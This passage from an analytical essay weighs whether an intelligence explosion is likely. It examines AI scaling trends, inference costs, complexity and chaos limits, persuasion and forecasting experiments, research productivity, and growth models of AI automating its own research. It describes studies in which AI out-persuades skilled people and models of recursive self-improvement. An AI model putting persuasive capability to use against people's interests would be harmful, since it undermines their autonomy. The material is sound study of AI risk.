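The same data can be described as an elasticity of 6.5, which sounds like steeply increasing returns, or as a gain of 15 points for every tenfold increase, which sounds like diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale cancels out when this elasticity is multiplied by the effect of capability on research, and that product is what matters for an explosion.

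The relation has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude of compute, with no clear sign so far that the gain per tenfold increase is shrinking. If it continued, the trillionfold improvement in software that Forethought considers possible would add 180 points. This would be a very long extrapolation, since GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are about 41 points apart on Epoch's figures. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they are not, because algorithms for the first stage of training have improved faster at the largest scales (2.5 times a year) than at small ones (1.5 times).

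The index has risen about as fast as expected. Ord's essay cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. That should add about 16 points a year to the index. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the actual trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This again fits Thorstad's pattern of exponential growth in the input and linear growth in the output.

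METR's time horizons have grown exponentially over the same period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase. The index rose by 24 points between those two models, or about four points for each doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's own estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024. The two measures may reflect much the same progress on different scales.

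Time horizons are also a measure of the kind Thorstad asked for. Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, this means the horizon grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. A doubling time of 89 days means it grew slightly more than in proportion to effective compute. This comparison is rough, and the later figure probably overstates the effect of training compute, because models were also using more compute on each task by then. Thorstad's other question, whether a system with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing AI, remains open.

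METR warns against reading too much into its recent numbers. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. In May it cautioned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The time horizon can no longer show whether the best models are following the trend.

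### Paying for thinking time

Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model think for longer on each request. Reasoning models do this by writing out their working at length before they answer.

The gains again follow the logarithm of the compute. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports Ord's reading of the chart, in which a hundred times as much thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from a hundred times as much thinking.

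In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, users have to pay for the improvement again with every task. For example, if a training run costs $1 billion and the model performs ten billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. If better answers require $10 of reasoning per task, the reasoning costs $100 billion in total, and that total grows with use.

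Some early uses of more computing power were very expensive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord describes a puzzle that his ten-year-old can solve and that an online worker would solve for less than $5. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve it.

Spending per task can rise without returns getting worse, because the tasks may be getting larger. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research distinguishes a model reasoning for longer about the same task from a model taking on a larger one. A job that takes a person 40 hours may well use 40 times as much compute as a one-hour job, which is the same amount of compute per hour of human work. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable amounts of reasoning.

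Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account but doubts that the burden will last. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips become cheaper to use. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at a yearly rate. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later.

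Epoch AI also questions the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has only a few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and other research has found that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope. These points weaken Ord's estimate but don't replace it, because the other research used far less compute than o1 did.

Epoch AI warns that heavily compressed models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so part of the fall in cost may not carry over to real work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a fixed benchmark score has dropped remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. In another article, Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to raise the price of the most capable systems even as cheaper ones improve.

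Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different prices. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls fivefold every year, while the hardest tasks that the newest models can do need ten times as much thinking as the year before. Last year's hardest tasks would then cost a fifth of what they did, while this year's would cost twice what last year's did when they were new. A laboratory that automates its research would pay the higher price only for work that its older systems can't do.

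Nobody knows how much of AI research falls into that category, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running models for research. That spending is clearly rising. They quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

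## What more intelligence achieves in the world

A more capable system does better only at tasks where better thinking helps. Some problems have too many possible answers to search. In others, tiny errors grow until prediction fails. Still others can't be solved faster than an experiment can be run in a laboratory or hospital.

### Too many possibilities

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a foundation looks for the best set of projects to fund by comparing every possible combination. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations. If the foundation's computer can handle at most 50 projects, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 70, because 20 more projects multiply the number of combinations by about a million. Extra speed helps much more with problems where the computation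 grows less steeply.

| How cost grows | Largest problem now | With 1,000 times the speed | With 1 million times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 50 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| As the square of size | 50 | 1,580 | 50,000 |
| As the cube of size | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Doubles with each item | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes him and fills in the steps of the argument. In shortened form they are:

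1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are of the kind whose cost explodes with size.
2. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
3. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
4. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
5. Even very intelligent machines will therefore change little.

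Naam applies the same reasoning to the design of AI. In one of his examples, a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of building a machine grows with the square of its intelligence. The new machine is twice as intelligent as its designer, but the best machine it can build is only √2 times as intelligent as the best its designer could build, at 2.83. That machine can build one of 3.36, and the series never passes 4. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) presents a harsher version as the case for an "intelligence fizzle", in which the gain is only the natural logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work then yield a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total only to 6.915.

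Gwern objects that Naam's calculation holds resources fixed. If every machine in Naam's series had twice the computing power, the series would approach 8 instead of 4. The ceiling therefore applies only while hardware is fixed, and a machine that can get more hardware can exceed it at a rising cost.

Gwern also objects to steps in the general argument. One objection is that most practical problems don't need a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, and no known method does this for every long list in a reasonable time. But by 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. Another objection is that the theory's most pessimistic results describe the worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. Programs have found the exact shortest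 route for particular lists of up to 85,900 cities, and others have solved planning problems with more than 100 million logical conditions.

These examples refute the claim that hard problems keep machines from useful work. They also support the critics in one respect, because a smarter system can improve only slightly on a very good approximation. Even an unlimited intelligence could shorten the world tour by less than 0.05%.

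An approximate answer doesn't help in code-breaking, because a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. But even if the mathematics of the code is sound, an attacker may be able to get the data through weaknesses in the system around it. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, such as intercepting computers in the mail, tapping cables and exploiting bugs.

A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argued that a self-improving machine might quickly meet diminishing returns, because circuit design and memory management include versions of problems with no known efficient solution. The commenter granted that the cases engineers face in practice may be regular enough to solve efficiently. Another commenter replied that hardware and software had already improved greatly and quickly.

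Complexity theory also leaves out how efficient a solver is. Two agents can face the same steep growth in computing time as problems get larger, while one works a thousand times as fast as the other. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that these limits probably apply to human brains too. To outdo people, machines would need only imperfect shortcuts that are better than the ones evolution gave people.

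### Small advantages in contests

Gwern argues that the consequences can be large even if the best agent is only slightly better than the rest. A shipping company that cut the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes would gain a major advantage, because shipping profit margins are only a few percent of revenue. Repetition also magnifies a small advantage. The table shows this for a player who wins 55 percent of single games, in matches without draws.

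| Games in the match | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

The effect depends on there being many separate rounds and a prize for whoever is ahead at the end. Traders and shipping companies are roughly in that position. Medical researchers mostly aren't, because being slightly better than other teams doesn't guarantee a cure. If none of the candidate drugs works, a team that ranks them 5 percent more accurately than its rivals still won't find a cure among them.

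The complexity argument therefore does not prove in general that superhuman AI would matter little. It does hold for problems that require an exact answer, have no useful regularities and cannot be avoided. Gwern concludes that anyone using the argument to establish limits on AI must show how computing power leads to performance on real tasks, and how that performance leads to economic or military results, though neither he nor Naam does this.

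### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and a half, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 100 times the initial error of current measurements. The forecast then lasts 1.5 × log₂ 100, or about 10 days. With measurements ten times as accurate, it lasts about 15 days; a hundred times as accurate, 20 days; and a million times as accurate, 40 days. Each tenfold cut in the initial error adds about five days.

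In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from simulations that a tenfold cut in initial error would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each refinement of the measurements extends forecasts by less than the last. Forecasters have since usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

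Machine learning has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting program, its best forecasts for 2020. With those conditions, the error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that followed. The same conditions reduced the error in another program, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 percent, so much of the correction made up for GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in the measurements.

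Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physical models, so AI models like it may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit on forecasts is less certain than it used to be, but the experiment with better starting conditions does not show how a forecaster could get those conditions in advance.

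A more intelligent forecaster could build better models, get more out of each measurement and choose better places for instruments, but the range of its forecasts would still grow only with the logarithm of its measurement precision. Sometimes it could control a process instead of predicting it. Gwern cites a remark attributed to von Neumann, who proposed to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, and a computer keeps them level by correcting their course many times a second, but nobody has managed to control storms in a similar way.

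### Problems that wait for the world

Many answers depend on experiments that nobody has run yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggests that people should estimate the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots achieve little once it has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that can be in short supply when intelligence is plentiful:

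- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and machines and people take time to respond.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- Intrinsic complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans: laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down many changes.
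- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum of energy.

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. For a tenfold speedup, everything that AI can't speed up must fit into a tenth of the time that research takes today. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials. Instant thinking would save at most the other four years, making the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast. Amodei's forecast therefore requires AI to shorten the trials as well.

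Dario Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, argues that more intelligence could speed up clinical trials, because trials are slow partly when drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He expects other factors to limit what intelligence achieves at first, but he thinks more intelligence will then make it possible to get around many of them, for instance by designing experiments that yield more information. He offers this as an informed guess.

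In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten points out that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. Researchers used each doubling to look for drugs and evaluate treatments, yet health improved slowly. Computing power is an imperfect comparison for intelligence, because computers did the calculations while people still chose the questions and designed the experiments. An AI that did those two jobs better than people might learn more from the same laboratory.

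How much more intelligence achieves depends partly on how much discovery depends on luck. The post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light finds discoveries faster only if its reach grows by more than the distance to the next discovery. The post expresses doubt that this happens, since many discoveries were made by people looking for something else. Amodei observes that the same few scientists often make several major discoveries, which would be odd if discovery were only luck. Both could be right if more skilled scientists make lucky discoveries more often.

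### A prediction about persuasion and forecasting

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI can far surpass people, as it does in chess, at only a few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they argue, chance causes an "irreducible error", and people already perform close to that limit. They predict, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are most confident of this when the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

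Persuasion has been tested more thoroughly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the experiments on political opinion, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

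To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion towards the proposal, compared with the control group.

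| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without restrictions | About 13 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how persuasive their earlier conversations had been, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

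The AI's advantage came from speed. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about human length at human speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

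This result fits diminishing returns better than the headline suggests. Messages with three times as many claims were about four points more persuasive. If the effect follows the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier large experiments by Hackenburg's group also found that persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts a model's writing was, and less on the model's size or on personalising the messages. A much more intelligent model might therefore persuade only somewhat better if it wrote no more claims than today's models do. But researchers have tested only existing models, all of which used much the same strategy.

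When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people against their own interest, which changing their opinion about policy doesn't do. The last experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, came closer. Canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Giving away a few pence costs the donor something, but many donors would say they wanted to help. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

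The human persuaders also worked alone, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text, which is the kind of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. So their prediction may still be correct as worded. But the experiments are evidence against their reason for it, since trained people were clearly not close to the limit of what a persuader can achieve in a text conversation. The experiments leave open whether the same is true face to face, or when the persuader is a friend or a doctor instead of a stranger.

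### Forecasting tournaments

The website Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two people came first and second in its spring 2026 tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI system came third. The blog estimates that the best AI systems scored about 31 in mid-2026 on a scale where professional forecasters score 36. They were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up in roughly six months if the trend continued. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus results and outside research, finds that AI systems are better than the public, competitive with active forecasters and worse than the best of them.

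Evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The institute presented one AI system's lead on these questions as a landmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells the predictions of skilled human forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that such systems may largely be copying the market. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that its forecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems now answer different ones.

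Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but *The copier line*, which has none, supports the same conclusion. It examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions by 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. A market price combines the judgement of many people, so this is close to the comparison with human teams that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. The critique *AI is not normal technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions among those already falsified or soon to be, but it is still a guess that the one about forecasting will be falsified soon.

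Machines may match the best human forecasters and then stop improving, if those people are already near the limit. Scores alone can't show whether they are. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability p, even a perfect forecaster scores p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.09 when p is 90 percent.

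Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus beat always answering 50 percent by 0.13, which implies a score of about 0.12. That score alone doesn't show how much room they have to improve. If every question had a true probability of 86 or 14 percent, a perfect forecaster would also score 0.12, and nobody could do better than the professionals. If someone who fully understood the outcomes could predict them with near certainty, almost all of the 0.12 would be avoidable error.

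The essay cites a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for American football and 6 percent for film revenues. But sports leagues keep teams evenly matched, which makes games harder to predict, and on Metaculus the forecasters' improvement over constant guessing is about three times as large as in the football data. The essay then makes three rough guesses about the best possible forecaster, based for example on how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. By these guesses, when skilled people give an event a 50 percent chance and it happens, such a forecaster would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent. The essay describes the calculation as partly napkin mathematics done with help from AI, so the range mainly illustrates what a modest improvement would look like.

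Machines can also forecast faster and more cheaply than people, an advantage that doesn't depend on being more accurate. One system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8, while a human team might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of a forecasting company told *Astral Codex Ten* that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He said it couldn't do so again because it had already taken most of the easy money. His account is only an anecdote, but it describes a common form of diminishing returns, in which taking the best opportunities leaves fewer for later.

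### Ability and achievement among people

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found no point beyond which higher scores on ability tests stopped helping. It used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Where ability made a difference, the relation was close to a straight line, and allowing for a curve explained on average only about 0.1 percent more of the variation.

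A Swedish study seems to contradict this. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the earnings of 59,000 men with their scores on the ability test for military service. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

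Brown and colleagues measure how later success varies with ability, while the Swedish study measures how ability varies with success. The results can differ because very able people are rare. Suppose one person in 50 is exceptionally able, and such people are five times as likely as everyone else to become top earners. They would still make up only about 9 percent of top earners, so the average ability of top earners would be unremarkable. The plateau suggests that luck, family or ambition separates the highest incomes from merely high ones, but it does not show that extra ability stopped raising a person's chances. Pay is also a poor measure of scientific achievement, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

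Like Yudkowsky, Gwern thinks that people differ very little in absolute terms. He notes, for example, that most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet he thinks these small differences in ability have large effects on who does leading research, and he cites a long-running American study of mathematically gifted children as evidence that this holds as high as IQ tests can measure reliably. These results are evidence against a plateau within the human range, but they can't show what happens beyond it, where there are no measurements.

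### From apes to humans

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky looks to evolution for evidence over a wider range. He observes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the usual fossil dates, the earlier step took a little over two million years and the later one somewhat less. Brain size roughly doubled in the earlier step and grew by about half in the later one. If the later step had needed ten times the effort of the earlier one, it would have taken more than 20 million years.

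Yudkowsky calls this version of his argument incredibly oversimplified. Time is only a rough measure of the amount of natural selection, since populations and selection pressures changed. Still, the evolutionary record shows no sign that improvements to the brain became drastically harder to find as it approached its present form.

Gwern compares animals by their number of neurons. A cat has about 760 million and a person 86 billion, or 113 times as many. He thinks that each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, and that people may not be so much smarter than other animals in absolute terms. Yet people remade the planet and went to the Moon. If he is right, adding neurons had enormous effects on the world despite bringing diminishing returns in intelligence.

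A common reply is that humans owe their success mostly to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet mainly because they learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations. Alone in an unfamiliar environment, even intelligent people often fail to find food that locals gather easily. Human brains have changed little in the last 10,000 years, while technology has changed enormously. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better on tasks that required learning from others.

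Brains matter as well as culture. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to speak or do arithmetic, despite being exposed to the same culture as the children. A modest improvement in the brain may have made cumulative culture possible, and culture then multiplied the value of that improvement. If so, this was a threshold effect, but one past threshold is weak evidence that another lies just above the human level.

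Yudkowsky instead argues from the same history that people could never reinvest the gains from agriculture, science and computers in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. But if culture accounts for part of the gap between apes and people, the gain from doing so might be smaller than that gap implies. Language models already get much of the benefit of human culture from the text they train on, so they already have part of what separated people from chimpanzees.

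## Whether smarter AI speeds up AI research enough

In most fields, each improvement takes more research than the one before. AI is unusual because better AI can also do more research, so an intelligence explosion depends on whether the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount each new improvement takes.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The fish in the shallows are easy to catch, and once they are gone each catch takes longer. Economists describe the same pattern as falling research productivity, meaning that a given amount of research produces less progress. He cites three examples:

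- Medicines: in the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- Farming: between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15 percent.
- Computer chips: between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell eighteen-fold, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Manufacturers kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more people and money into research.

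Thorstad thinks AI researchers would escape only part of this problem. Human researchers have to master a growing body of knowledge before they can add to it, and this would be less of an obstacle for machines, which are good at storing knowledge. But he thinks the main difficulty is that once someone has made the easy discoveries, only harder ones remain, for humans and machines alike. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

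Falling research productivity is not enough to show that a self-improving system would slow down, as the chip figures illustrate. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, while research increased eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, and each doubling of the count took only about 14 percent more research than the last. If chips had done their own research, and chips twice as good had done twice as much of it, progress would have accelerated sharply.

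### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's recalcitrance

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that design ability rises at least in step with intelligence. As evidence, he compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

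Thorstad objects that the example comes from the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still doubt that they will stay high. He also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Restating the argument in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, and his achievement suggests that he was far better at design than the average person, not slightly better. These objections leave the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence, though they don't show that it is false.

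Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. If a system works on its own improvement, optimization power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles.

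To support the halving, Bostrom assumes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which is about the historical rate for hardware and software together. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since each doubling of chip capacity came to need eighteen times as much research. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

Whether recalcitrance has risen depends on how intelligence is measured. Recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of intelligence, whereas Thorstad's eighteen-fold increase is in the effort needed to double the transistor count. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start. The research needed per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence rises in proportion to transistor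 count, recalcitrance fell by the same factor, which is not far from what Bostrom assumes. If intelligence instead rises by one unit each time the transistor count doubles, recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold, as Thorstad says. His reply to Bostrom depends mainly on his separate argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

Thorstad is more persuasive about Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Some of these reasons rest on ordinary improvements, such as faster hardware or training a system on the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements will happen, but points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has benefited from it only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, which is possible, but he gives no evidence that it is likely.

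Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, it cancels out the growth in optimization power, and the system's intelligence increases by the same amount each year. Recalcitrance could rise this way if the system makes the easiest improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one.

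He then examines prediction, which he considers part of every intelligent task. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. But accuracy can't improve once a calculation is exact, and hardware limits speed. By definition, the starting assumptions are whatever the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them. Data has to come from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very much just by modifying itself.

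Benthall's argument shows that these limits exist but not how close they are, and Forethought's rough estimate of a trillionfold improvement from software would put them far off. The argument also applies only to a system cut off from new hardware and data, both of which AI companies buy in large quantities. Benthall says his point about recalcitrance is not decisive.

### The growth equation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems did all the research and computing power stayed fixed. They start with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers.

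Suppose the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50 percent more than the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and efficiency becomes infinite in month eight. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

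Economists describe the same process with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It can be built up in steps, with A for the efficiency of the algorithms and L for the amount of research labour:

1. Research improves efficiency. If each researcher contributes an amount δ per year, A rises by δL per year.
2. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so L becomes L^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers achieve only 1.74 times as much.
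3. Past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are. Multiplying by A^(1−β) gives a yearly rise of δL^λA^(1−β). The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, A grows by a smaller percentage each year.
4. AI now supplies the labour. A fixed amount of computing power C can run more AI researchers as efficiency rises, so L = CA.
5. Substituting this for L gives a yearly rise of δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

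Ord takes the fourth step from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. It assumes that AI does all the research, but Davidson and Houlden have also modelled a mix of human and AI labour in which AI's share rises over time.

Growth is faster than exponential if the exponent on A is above 1, which happens if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, researchers duplicate work and ideas get harder to find, but the return is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3, so progress still accelerates. Diminishing returns slow progress down only if they reduce the return below 1.

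The equation also puts the earlier arguments on one scale. The table assumes that researchers never duplicate work, so λ is 1.

| Assumption | β | Return to research | Exponent on A | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: recalcitrance halves | 0 | Unlimited | 2 | Hyperbolic |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 | Hyperbolic |
| Constant recalcitrance | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| Benthall: recalcitrance doubles | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Linear |

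The chip row shows what would have happened if chips had done their own research, with nothing else holding them back.

Small differences in the exponent have large effects over time. With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, while with an exponent of 1.2, each takes 13 percent less time. In the next table, the first doubling takes six months.

| Exponent | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold gain |
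|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 | 10 years |
| 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | Just under 3 years |

The starting speed also matters. If the first doubling took one month, even an exponent of 0.8 would give a thousandfold gain in about 20 months.

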